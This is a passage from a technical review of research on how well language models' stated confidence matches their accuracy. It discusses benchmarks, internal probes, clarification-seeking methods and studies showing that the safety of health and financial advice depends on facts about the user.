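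A model's stated confidence also depends on the response format. Ghosh and colleagues asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They had set a minimum correlation of 0.60 between formats in advance, but the actual correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the third format, a right answer scored one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering had a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right was above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90% or more.

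### Results from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models the 200 ConfidenceBench questions three times each. A model that guessed at random and always stated 25% would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and a person with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite last at 0.367.

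The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so models with equal scores can differ in both. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76%, but Claude's confidence was closer to its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.069 against Gemini's 0.086. The human baseline came from a single volunteer, so the comparison shows only that these models scored about as well as one careful person.

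Michael and colleagues first published their study plan, then tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles and underconfident on easy science questions, a pattern psychologists have long observed in people.

To study this pattern, the researchers built a test called LifeEval. Each prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses how old the person will be at death and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the true probability from US Social Security life tables by adding the chances of death at each age within the range. Even the best possible guesses would fall within the range only 57% of the time on average, because people of the same sex who reach the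 same age die at widely different ages.

For the one-year range, models stated 34% confidence on average when the true probability was about 10%. For the 20-year range, they stated 81% when it was 92%. The five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better than the six ordinary chat models. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the chat models, and their confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94, against 0.48. Some models had probably memorised the tables. An AI judge found strong evidence of this in 22% of all replies and in more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models were still overconfident on narrow ranges when the researchers kept only replies with no such evidence.

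Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three small reasoning models gave confidence figures below 50% in fewer than one in twenty replies, and gave high figures for wrong answers as well as right ones. Further training with a reward for calibration lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of one of these models, but did not make it better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

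### Signals inside the model

A model's internal state may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence does. This state is a list of thousands of numbers computed while the model processes a prompt. Researchers can fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict, for example, whether the answer will be right. The weights define a direction, and the cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if at right angles and −1 if opposite.

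In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it would state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about confidence. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 throughout the model. When they used ten directions for each signal instead of one, the two sets were about as far apart as random sets.

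They then pushed the model's internal state along the confidence direction until its stated confidence matched the accuracy probe's estimate. On maths problems, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B. So these models' internal states contained usable information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not reflect.

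*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B. On trivia questions, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. The spread of its probabilities for the first token scored 0.701, and an internal probe scored 0.805. A preregistered attempt to train the model to report the better signal lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.509, because nearly all the training examples had high confidence. A second, unplanned attempt added examples with low confidence and reached 0.774, but the model then stated either 5% or 95% almost every time, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points.

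Other results make the gap look less general. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a single internal representation explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in confidence based on token probabilities. This suggests that both measures imperfectly reflect one signal, which was itself poor at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59). *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) compared probes with the answers models gave rather than with their stated confidence. The probe beat the model's own forced choices by 0.46 at 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.07 at 4 billion. Miao and Ungar's models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models are thought to have, so the gap they found may not exist in the chatbots most people use.

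Closing the gap between a model's stated confidence and its internal signal would help with factual uncertainty. But researchers fit the accuracy probe that reads this signal to the same answer keys the benchmarks use, so even stated confidence that matched the signal perfectly would measure the model's chance of matching the key.

### One right answer for every asker

In a quiz, whether an answer is right depends only on the question and the answer. If a pharmacology textbook is the answer key, the ibuprofen answer is right for everyone. A model that gives it with 99% confidence gets an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001, even when the user has kidney disease.

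If Y in the earlier entropy formula is whether the answer matches the key, learning who is asking cannot change Y, so I(Y;C|X) is zero. The test therefore has no applicability uncertainty to measure, and a model that ignores its users can get the same perfect score as one that asks about their kidney health. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged this limit, writing that evaluating an answer addresses "a question about the world" and that the answer's validity is an external fact even when the model proposed it.

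The published descriptions of the main tests show how far this applies:

| Test | What the questions contain | Facts about the person asking | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalibratedMath (Lin) | Arithmetic | None | A correct number |
| TriviaQA, SciQ, BoolQ | General knowledge and science | None | One fixed answer |
| LSAT-AR, SAT-EN | Logic puzzles and reading passages | None | One fixed option |
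| HaluEval | A proposed answer to check against a passage | None | A fixed true or false label |
| ConfidenceBench | Physical puzzles, maths, words from books, obscure facts | None in the published examples | One fixed option |
| LifeEval | A prediction of age at death | None, but always gives the subject's age and sex | A probability from life tables |

Fifty of the questions in ConfidenceBench are "unknowable" because they depend on missing information, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The better models rightly treated their answers as guesses but were too cautious, often stating 25% confidence when they were right more often than that. But the missing information is about Madrid, so nothing users could say about themselves would change the correct option.

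LifeEval comes closer, because its right answer changes with facts about a person. A man of 80 has different survival odds from a man of 25, and a model that gave both the same prediction and confidence would lose points. However, the prompt always includes the person's age and sex, and the answer key depends only on those two facts. A smoker and a marathon runner of the same age and sex have the same "true" probability. LifeEval therefore tests whether a model uses the personal facts it is given. To test whether a model allows for missing facts, the researchers would have to leave out the age or sex.

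Calibration can carry over from one task to another, but it often transfers poorly, even between factual tests. GPT-3 stayed moderately calibrated on types of arithmetic it hadn't trained on. A defender of these benchmarks could cite this as some support for the view that calibration is a general skill, so a model that is well calibrated on trivia will probably also express appropriate uncertainty about its users. But Wang and colleagues compared a model's results on two sets of maths problems and found that accuracy was 39% lower on the harder set, while average confidence was only 10% lower. Whether a model lowers its confidence enough when a user may have left out something relevant, such as a pregnancy, therefore needs to be tested separately.

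### Tests that leave information out

A few studies remove information. For *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) wrote 45 fictional cases in which a patient had either probable Alzheimer-type decline or memory problems caused by depression. Some cases left out details such as a relative's account or the results of cognitive tests. The stated confidence of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, averaged 81% when the details were complete and consistent, and 71% when some were missing. So at least one model's stated confidence falls when details about a person are missing.

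But a case that Nazzal built to point towards Alzheimer's kept that diagnosis in the answer key however many details were missing. Excluding the cases he had designed to be undecidable, the model still got 94% of the incomplete ones right. Its lower confidence therefore made its calibration worse, leaving it 21 points underconfident on incomplete cases, compared with 16 on complete ones. Lower confidence would have improved its calibration only if the missing details had sometimes reversed the correct diagnosis, as a decision-changing fact reverses advice.

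In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. In one experiment, they added warnings that clinical details might be incomplete but left the questions unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 82% and 84%. A model could safely ignore these warnings because the questions still contained all the information needed. In the other experiment, they replaced the right option with "insufficient information", which tests whether a model can reject three wrong answers. Neither experiment removed or changed a fact about a patient.

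van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, removed the paragraphs that accompany reading questions and measured how often GPT-4o mini gave the same answer over ten attempts. On questions that depended on the paragraph, accuracy fell to 5%, but on average about half of the ten answers still agreed. When asked what "AFC" stood for without a paragraph about American football, the model consistently gave the name of an Asian football body. The missing paragraph was about the world rather than the user, but a model could make the same mistake about people by assuming that everyone with a sore back is a healthy adult.

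*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) cut off the second half of users' last messages about their health, and judges assessed whether the model noticed. In one case, GPT-5.5 wrote a detailed three-month plan for postpartum depression without saying that anything might be missing. The judges' verdicts are evidence about the model's behaviour, but they don't show what probability it would have assigned to the plan suiting the user.

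### Asking "how likely is this to be right for me?"

A user could ask for a probability that covers both kinds of uncertainty, and there is no mathematical reason a model couldn't answer well. Some models can already give good probabilities about a person from a few details, as the reasoning models in LifeEval did. Researchers could score the answers with the usual formulas if the answer key recorded whether the advice was right for each user, for instance as judged by a doctor with the user's medical records.

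That would be a real improvement, since a model that always assumed a healthy user would finally lose points for it. But the combined number would still hide where the doubt comes from. Call the model's probability that the general rule behind its advice is true its *claim confidence*, and its probability that the advice is right for this user, given that the rule is true, its *fit confidence*. If the advice can't be right when the rule is false, then:

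P(right for this user) = claim confidence × fit confidence

A model with 99% claim confidence and 81% fit confidence would state 80% confidence. So would a model with 81% claim confidence and 99% fit confidence, although only the first would benefit much from more information from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the related point that calibration metrics do not distinguish between doubt caused by incomplete input and doubt caused by missing knowledge.

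If both models are calibrated, each has an expected Brier score of 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so the test score wouldn't distinguish them either. A developer could also improve the score without making the advice fit users any better. Suppose a new version raises claim confidence from 90% to 99%, with good reason, while fit confidence stays at 80%. The combined figure rises from 72% to 79% and the expected Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but the new version is no better at finding out which users have kidney disease.

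A user also can't tell whether the words "for me" had any effect. A model might reply "95%" because it estimated that few people who ask have a relevant illness, or because it answered as if the question were only about the drug. Getting a different figure after adding "for me" would not settle this, because stated confidence changed so much between formats in Ghosh and colleagues' study that the change in wording alone could explain the difference. Asking separately for the probability that the facts are right and the probability that the advice fits the user, as researchers have begun to do with AI agents, would at least show which one the model had changed.

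## Methods that detect uncertainty caused by missing information

Asking a model for two probabilities instead of one relies on the model to identify the source of its uncertainty. Most researchers who want to isolate the effect of missing information instead change the question or the instructions and measure how the model's output changes.

The simplest check is to repeat the question and see whether the answers differ. This fails when a model fills in the missing information the same way every time. In van Buuren's test with missing paragraphs, varying answers gave a useful warning sign on 175 of the 400 questions that GPT-4o mini could answer with the paragraph. On another 41, it gave the same wrong answer almost every time.

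### Answering several clarified versions

Input clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues first released in 2023, varies the question itself. It has four steps:

1. A language model writes several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one of them would be that "this country" means the US.
2. The model under test answers each clarified question repeatedly, and a language model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
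3. A program pools the answers to all the clarified questions and calculates the entropy of the pool, which is the total uncertainty.
4. The program calculates the entropy of the answers to each clarified question separately, averages those figures, and subtracts the average from the total.

The result is the mutual information from the earlier entropy formula, except that Y is now the model's answer rather than whether the advice suits the user. A high value means the answer depends heavily on which clarification is true. The table shows three invented cases, each with four equally likely clarifications.

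| Question | Clarifications | Answers | Total | Due to clarifications | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen for a sore back? | Two healthy adults, a kidney patient, a pregnant woman | "Yes" for the healthy adults, "ask a doctor first" for the others | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Ibuprofen for a sore back? | Tablets or capsules, upper or lower back | "Yes" every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is there life on Europa? | Four definitions of "life" | "Probably" half the time under each | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

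The method gets the first and last rows right. It attributes all the doubt about ibuprofen to missing facts about the user, and none of the doubt about Europa to the wording of the question. But the middle row has the same ibuprofen question with clarifications that cover only the product and the location of the pain, and it scores zero even though a kidney patient may have sent the question.

Hou and colleagues' results suggest that their calculation works well when it is given the right clarifications, and that writing those clarifications is the weak step. They tested the method on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a set of trivia-style questions, many of which have more than one right answer. The answer to "What is the lowest # on the FM dial", for example, depends on the country. With GPT-4 writing the clarifications, the score separated ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of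 0.717. Repeating the unclarified question scored 0.549, and asking the model directly about the ambiguity scored 0.550. With the dataset's own clarifications instead of GPT-4's, the AUROC rose to 0.898.

Hou and colleagues treat the leftover term as a rough estimate of what the model doesn't know, while acknowledging that this departs from the usual definition. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, point out that some of this uncertainty would remain even if the model knew everything, because outcomes can be random even when the question is clear. In the ibuprofen example, a healthy user might still get indigestion.

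Vashurin and colleagues therefore use three terms, which correspond closely to person, chance and facts. They call the part caused by what the user left out *specification uncertainty*. They estimate the part caused by gaps in the model's knowledge by measuring how much versions of the model with different parameters disagree.

In a test with Gemma E4B, a small Google model, specification uncertainty detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.668, compared with 0.507 and 0.546 for the other two terms. Separating the terms helped less on 1,000 pairs of intact and deliberately damaged questions, where specification uncertainty scored 0.771 and total uncertainty calculated without any clarifications scored 0.761. Crude damage makes a model's answers vary even without clarifications, so separating the terms is mainly useful when the missing information is less obvious.

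### Counting interpretations instead of answers

Clarification ensembling is supposed to measure whether a question leaves out important information, but gaps in the model's knowledge and sensitivity to phrasing can distort the score. A model that has never learned that ibuprofen can harm the kidneys will answer "yes" for both the healthy adult and the kidney patient, so the score will wrongly indicate that nothing important is missing. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) calls this error *suppression*. It calls the reverse error *inflation*, which occurs when the model gives different answers to two clarifications with the same meaning because they are worded differently.

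To test for this, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. A score that measured ambiguity alone would have stayed the same. On AmbigQA, using a smaller model from the same family lowered the AUROC by up to 0.042. The pattern was less consistent on two other benchmarks, and in one comparison the smaller model did better.

Their alternative uses only the clarifications, not the answers. A language model writes clarifications, groups those with the same meaning, and can also estimate how likely each meaning is. The score is the entropy of the distribution over meanings. In the first row of the table, the healthy adult accounts for half the clarifications, and the kidney patient and the pregnant woman for a quarter each, which gives 1.5 bits. The model's knowledge of kidneys no longer affects the score, provided that the model lists the kidney patient.

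On average across three benchmarks, this method had an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for clarification ensembling. Most of the gain came from the benchmarks on images and database queries, and the two methods scored almost the same on AmbigQA. The new method also uses far fewer output tokens, 157 per AmbigQA question instead of 645. However, an AUROC of 0.633 means that it ranks an ambiguous question above a clear one less than two-thirds of the time.

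Leaving out the answers also means that the score can be high when the missing information wouldn't change the advice. If the four clarifications were that the user is a teacher, a driver, a nurse or retired, the score would be 2 bits, higher than for the kidney patient and the pregnant woman, though the advice on ibuprofen might be the same for all four. Nahum and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts differences that don't affect the answer, but argue that these can matter later in a conversation. Someone who asks for the world's tallest building may get the same answer whether they mean the highest floor or the highest tip, but the answer to a follow-up question could depend on which they meant. In the ibuprofen case, though, asking about the user's job would waste their time.

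A method for advice probably needs answers, because they show whether a fact would change the decision, but the answers don't have to come from the model's memory. A model with the FDA label in its prompt could use the label to answer for each type of user, which would reduce suppression without treating every difference between people as important.

### Vague medical questions

In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) address a case very similar to that of the sore back. Their opening example is a user who asks "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" and gives no personal details. No existing medical benchmark contained questions like this, so they had GPT-4o make exam questions vaguer by leaving out clinical details, replacing specific descriptions with broad ones, or adding mild contradictions.

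They then gave both versions to four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded each model's internal state at the end of the question, before it answered. A linear probe on that state distinguished the vague versions from the originals with an AUROC between 0.887 and almost 1, depending on the model and dataset. Asking the models directly gave an AUROC between 0.436 and 0.828. The probe adds little delay because it doesn't need repeated answers, but it works only for models whose internal states are accessible.

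To simulate a user who supplies the missing details, the researchers replaced a vague question with its original version whenever the probe's score exceeded 0.5. Accuracy rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 48.6% to 59.4%. This is good evidence that missing details cause wrong medical answers, but weaker evidence that the probe is useful, because every question in this test was vague. A system that always asked for clarification would presumably have done at least as well, and the test did not penalize needless requests.

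The near-perfect AUROC is also hard to interpret because GPT-4o wrote all the vague questions and none of the clear ones, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) raises this concern about similar work, noting that rewritten questions differ from the originals in systematic, superficial ways. Its own ambiguity predictors reached only 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, where no model had rewritten the questions. A useful control would be to have GPT-4o reword the clear medical questions too, without removing any information.

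The score can fall while the system still lacks information it asked for, as a sample conversation from Liu, Li and colleagues shows. A user with an itchy red rash asks how to treat it. The probe gives the question a score of 0.82, so the system asks for more details, including the user's age, medical history and current medications. The user replies only that the rash appeared after they tried a scented lotion, and that there is no swelling or fever. The score falls to 0.39, and the model suggests hydrocortisone cream and possibly an antihistamine tablet, even though it still doesn't know the user's age, history or medications. The researchers warn that the score reflects how a question is worded and shouldn't be read as a measure of whether the user's medical context is complete.

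### Ambiguity and the prediction of errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues instead use ambiguity to predict whether an answer is wrong. If a model's answers to a clear question vary, it is probably making mistakes, but answers to an ambiguous question may vary because several are right. The researchers therefore trained one error predictor for ambiguous questions and another for clear ones, and weighted the two outputs by the estimated probability that the question was ambiguous.

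They scored the predictions by how well these would help a system withhold wrong answers, where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-14B, a predictor based on the entropy of repeated answers improved from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. TriviaQA is usually treated as unambiguous, but the researchers estimate that about 16% of its questions are ambiguous. A predictor that combined six uncertainty measures improved much less, from 0.555 to 0.571 on AmbigQA and from 0.787 to 0.795 on TriviaQA. The researchers chose their settings using the same questions they reported results for, which may have inflated the results slightly.

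The paper counts an answer as right if it matches any of the accepted answers, which would be dangerous for personal advice. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has two accepted answers, 256 in total or 21 before the difficulty levels off. Using entropy alone, the predictor gave the model's answer a 74% chance of being wrong. A version that took ambiguity into account gave it a 0% chance, since either number was acceptable. On a small set of contested yes-or-no questions, every model scored 100% on the ambiguous ones because both "yes" and "no" were acceptable.

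By that standard, "yes, take ibuprofen" counts as right for the kidney patient because it is right for somebody. Predicting whether advice is wrong for a particular user would often require the opposite adjustment, because when people who send the same prompt need different answers, a single answer is more likely to be wrong for the person who receives it.

### Naming the source of the doubt

The methods described so far produce a score, and a developer decides what to do with it. A model could instead identify why it is unsure and choose a remedy. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ConfuseBench, a benchmark of 650 cases. In some, the model lacks a document it needs and should search for one. In others, the question is unclear and the model should ask the user, or the problem is too hard to answer directly and the model should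 reason step by step.

The best of six models, Qwen2.5-72B, chose the right remedy 55% of the time, and GPT-4o 49%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Always treating the question as unclear would be right in about 38% of cases, and Llama-3-70B, at 41%, did little more than that. It recognised 97% of the unclear questions but only 12% of the cases where a document was missing and 2% of the problems that were too hard for it. GPT-4o was also biased towards treating the question as unclear, but less strongly. In one example, a user wants the best yoga class in New York, the only document supplied is about London, and the model may ask whether the user meant London.

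The researchers told the models to choose among three remedies, so this bias towards attributing uncertainty to the question doesn't show how often a model would detect missing information on its own. Models seldom ask for clarification unprompted.

Liu, Peng and colleagues improved the choice between reasoning more, searching and asking the user by having the model write its follow-up question first. If that question only repeats the original, the model probably needs to reason more. Otherwise, the researchers can give the model a made-up answer to the follow-up and ask for a different one. For "Which city are you referring to?", a model given "New York" can easily offer "London", which suggests that only the user can answer. For a factual question, the model tends to repeat the answer it was given, which suggests that it should search. This method raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 49% to 61%.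 It would probably work for "Do you have kidney disease?", since both "yes" and "no" are plausible, but only if the model wrote that question in the first place.

Whether to ask or search is less obvious for facts about a person. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) includes a decision rule for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as placing orders. Under this rule, preferences such as colour or shipping speed have to come from the user, while the agent looks up or verifies concrete facts, including the user's own order number and email address. That makes sense for a shop with a customer database. A kidney diagnosis is also a concrete fact, but an agent without access to medical records would have to ask the user about it.

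*Vision* (2026), a paper on proactive assistants, distinguishes more finely among questions to the user. An assistant that doesn't know someone's general preference could ask whether they usually want the blinds closed in the afternoon sun. One that knows the preference but not the situation could ask whether they are working on the screen right now. If the problem is an unreliable sensor, waiting might be better than interrupting. Advice has similar cases. A diagnosis may stay the same for years, while a pregnancy or a new prescription can make last month's answer out of date.

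### An agent that reports two numbers

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) comes closest to asking a model separately for its doubt about the facts and its doubt about the user. At each step of a task, the agent reports two numbers from 0 to 1. The first, *request uncertainty*, is how incompletely the user has specified the goal. A score of 0 means the goal has only one interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The second, *action confidence*, is how likely the agent's next action is to help, given its current understanding of the goal. The agent must ask for clarification if request uncertainty is 0.5 or more.

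The method needs only a prompt, so it works with commercial models whose internal states are hidden. In June 2026, Matsnev tested it on five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2, using modified versions of two benchmarks. In ALFWorld, an agent does household tasks in a text simulation. In WebShop, it buys products from a simulated store. He made half the tasks in each benchmark underspecified by removing details, so "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere", and a request for a black leather item might no longer mention the color or material. When an agent asked for clarification on one of these tasks, it received the original instruction.

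The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that were needed) with recall (the share of underspecified tasks that led to one). Matsnev compared his method with two others in which the agent reports a single confidence figure. One discards the figure after each step, and the other keeps it in the agent's history.

| | ALFWorld, mean F1 | WebShop, mean F1 |
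|---|---|---|
| One figure, discarded | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One figure, kept | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Two figures | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Asking on every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On the household tasks, the two-figure method improved F1 by 73% over the first alternative and by 36% over the second. The last row is for an agent that always asks, and its figures follow from the design rather than from Matsnev's experiments. Since half the tasks are underspecified, this agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and therefore an F1 of 0.67. The two-figure method scores only slightly higher than that on household tasks and much lower on shopping.

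F1 penalizes needless questions only lightly, so accuracy is a fairer comparison. The agents correctly decided whether to ask on 68% of household tasks, compared with 50% for a policy of always asking. On shopping tasks they were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.1 had a shopping F1 of only 0.151. It asked questions on roughly one in ten of the underspecified requests, and most of the requests it questioned were complete.

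The shopping results may be so poor because a request stripped of details doesn't look incomplete. Many products match "a shirt under $50", so an agent can easily find one, while a long list of requirements gives it more to be unsure about. If so, short health questions will probably cause the same problem. "Should I take ibuprofen for my back?" is a complete sentence with an easy answer, and an agent could reasonably rate its request uncertainty close to zero.

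The second number, the agents' action confidence, was also too high. It exceeded their success rate under all three methods, and for GPT-5.1 the expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev concludes that the figures can help rank actions but can't be read as probabilities. Reporting more numbers also seemed to make the agents slightly worse at their tasks. Average success across five benchmarks was 28.6% when the agents discarded their confidence, 27.8% when they kept it and 27.0% when they reported both figures. Each combination of model, method and benchmark had only 100 tasks, so these small differences could be due to chance. But GPT-5.1's success on a benchmark of realistic websites fell from 32.1% to 19.2%, and Matsnev found failed attempts in which the agent used much of its reasoning to debate whether the request was complete.

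### Facts the prompt does not hint at

Most of these methods were built for unclear wording or for tasks with a detail removed, and in both cases the prompt usually contains a clue to what is missing. "This country" suggests the question "which country?", and "put a mug somewhere" doesn't say where. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests an even simpler case, in which one fact is missing and the model has to choose, from a list of questions, the one that would supply it. For example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model needs to know how many she started with to work out how many are left. The leading models of the time chose correctly more than 80% of the time on school maths but only 40–50% on logic and planning problems, sometimes even when they could solve the complete version.

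In the egg problem, the missing number is part of the equation, but nothing in the sentence about the sore back suggests kidney disease. A model has to know that kidney disease affects whether ibuprofen is safe and consider that this user might have it. Litvak and Liu (2026), in *The Severance Problem*, argue that telling models to ask more questions doesn't fully solve this, because they ask only about the kinds of fact they are already considering. Asked about a job offer, a model may ask about salary and commuting but never about whether the user has a sick parent.

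Litvak and Liu propose adding a list of categories to the prompt, including health and medications, money and dependents, past attempts, and emotional state, each marked "unknown" until the user fills it in. They tested five models on 30 requests for advice from ten invented people. For each request, they wrote down in advance which personal facts mattered, including two or three that could change whether the advice was safe. GPT-5.2 judged the replies. Depending on the model, replies identified an average of 1.8 to 2.6 relevant missing facts without the list and 3.5 to 5.8 with it. The share of Llama 3.3 70B's replies that contained harmful advice fell from 19% without the list to 4% with it.

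Stored information about the user had the opposite effect on how many missing facts the models identified. With memory but no list, they identified only 1.1 to 2.2, and 4% to 12% of their replies contained made-up information, compared with 1% or less without memory. Having some information about a user seems to make a model respond as if it had enough.

The list widens what a model considers, but it doesn't produce a probability that the advice fits. It can also grow longer without including the missing fact that matters most. Clarification ensembling could estimate the probability if its clarifications described different people instead of different meanings. For a question about ibuprofen, a model would generate descriptions of users with and without kidney disease, pregnancies and prescriptions, in proportion to how common such users are among people who ask. It would look up the right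 advice for each user in a drug label or guideline, and weight any differences by the harm wrong advice would cause. Estimating the frequencies would be the hardest part, because a model's guesses about who is asking may be as poor as its guesses about what they mean.

The test questions would also have to change, because deleting words from a complete question leaves traces that a probe can learn to recognise. A better test would use equally clear questions, some with the same right answer for everyone and others whose answer depends on the person. A method that scored "Is ibuprofen good for back pain?" well above "Is there life on Europa?" would be detecting something other than vague wording. Even then, the score could show only that the model should find out more about the user.

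## How the safety of the same advice changes with the user

Several research groups have tested how much knowing the user matters by keeping the question the same and varying either the user or the amount of information available about the user.

### The same reply, rated twice

A *context-blind rating* of advice is based only on the question and the reply, while a *context-aware rating* of the same reply is also based on a description of the user. Because the reply is the same, any consistent difference between the two ratings comes from the description. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used this comparison for advice on health and money.

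They collected 2,700 Reddit posts on eight themes, including debt, buying a home, losing weight and caring for a parent. GPT-4o turned the posts that asked for advice into general questions without personal details, and two researchers chose six questions per theme. One question was how to choose between paying off debt and investing.

People with a postgraduate degree and experience in healthcare or financial advice then wrote profiles of fictional clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. Each profile covered 14 items, such as income, debt, family, health and technical skill. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems at once. The researchers kept three profiles per vulnerability level for each theme.

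GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions without seeing a profile. OpenAI's o3 then judged each reply on how likely harm was, how severe it would be and how well the reply guarded against it, and gave an overall safety score from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe).

| Advice | Without a profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
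| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For highly vulnerable users, the rating fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). The drop was similar for all three models. For users with low vulnerability, the rating rose.

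Blind ratings may still be about right on average, because the study had equal numbers of profiles at each vulnerability level and real users may not divide that way. Suppose 50% of the people asking have low vulnerability, 40% medium and 10% high. GPT-5's financial advice would then average 5.16 when rated with profiles, slightly above its blind rating of 5.04, and its health advice would average 4.80, below its blind rating of 5.08. The blind ratings would be nearly right overall but about two points too high for the most vulnerable users, much as the 82% figure for ibuprofen was right on average but wrong for the kidney patient.

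In one of two cases that Kempermann and colleagues describe in detail, a user asks how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The reply recommends eating a little less, weighing yourself once or twice a week and measuring your waist every two weeks. The user's profile describes a 17-year-old who has recently regained weight after anorexia, for whom such tracking could trigger a relapse. The reply ends by telling people with "a history of disordered eating" to check with a professional. This is a stated condition, because it names the fact that changes the decision, although the researchers call it a generic disclaimer. Its weakness is that it comes after all the instructions and doesn't explain that following them could be dangerous.

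The financial case is less clear. A single father who earns $18,000 a year and owes $3,500 on credit cards asks what to do with a small inheritance. The reply suggests putting it in a savings account while he decides. The researchers object that he would lose money, because his cards charge over 20% interest while savings earn about 4%. But the reply's next step includes paying off high-interest debt, and at those rates each month of delay would cost him about $47. The researchers also criticize the jargon, fairly, since he has little technical knowledge. The advice was mostly sound but hard to follow, yet it counts as unsafe for him, as does the diet advice, which was dangerous because facts were missing.

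### Adding personal facts to the question

Real users may give more information about themselves than these bare questions contained. To test whether that would help, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question. They chose the facts using two rankings of the profile's 14 items. Professionals ranked the items by how much they mattered for safe advice, and 100 regular chatbot users per theme ranked them by how likely they would be to mention each one.

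The extra facts helped highly vulnerable users most, raising their context-aware ratings from about 3 to almost 4. But ratings with and without the full profile still differed by about one point. Including the five most relevant facts reduced the difference from 1.7–1.9 points to 0.7–0.9 in finance, and from more than 2 points to 1.3–1.4 in health.

Even when users volunteered the five facts that professionals considered most important, the advice they received looked safer to a judge who saw only the conversation than to one who knew their circumstances. This suggests that companies cannot close the gap just by teaching users to write fuller questions, and that evaluators still need user profiles even if their test prompts include realistic details.

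The researchers' choice of ranking also made little difference. The top five items in the two rankings overlapped by an average of 4.5 for health and 3.75 for finance, so people seem willing to mention most of what professionals want to know. But they were ranking a list, which is easier than thinking of a relevant fact unprompted. "Health status" was also a single item on that list, so someone might rank it first and still not think to mention kidney disease when asking about a sore back.

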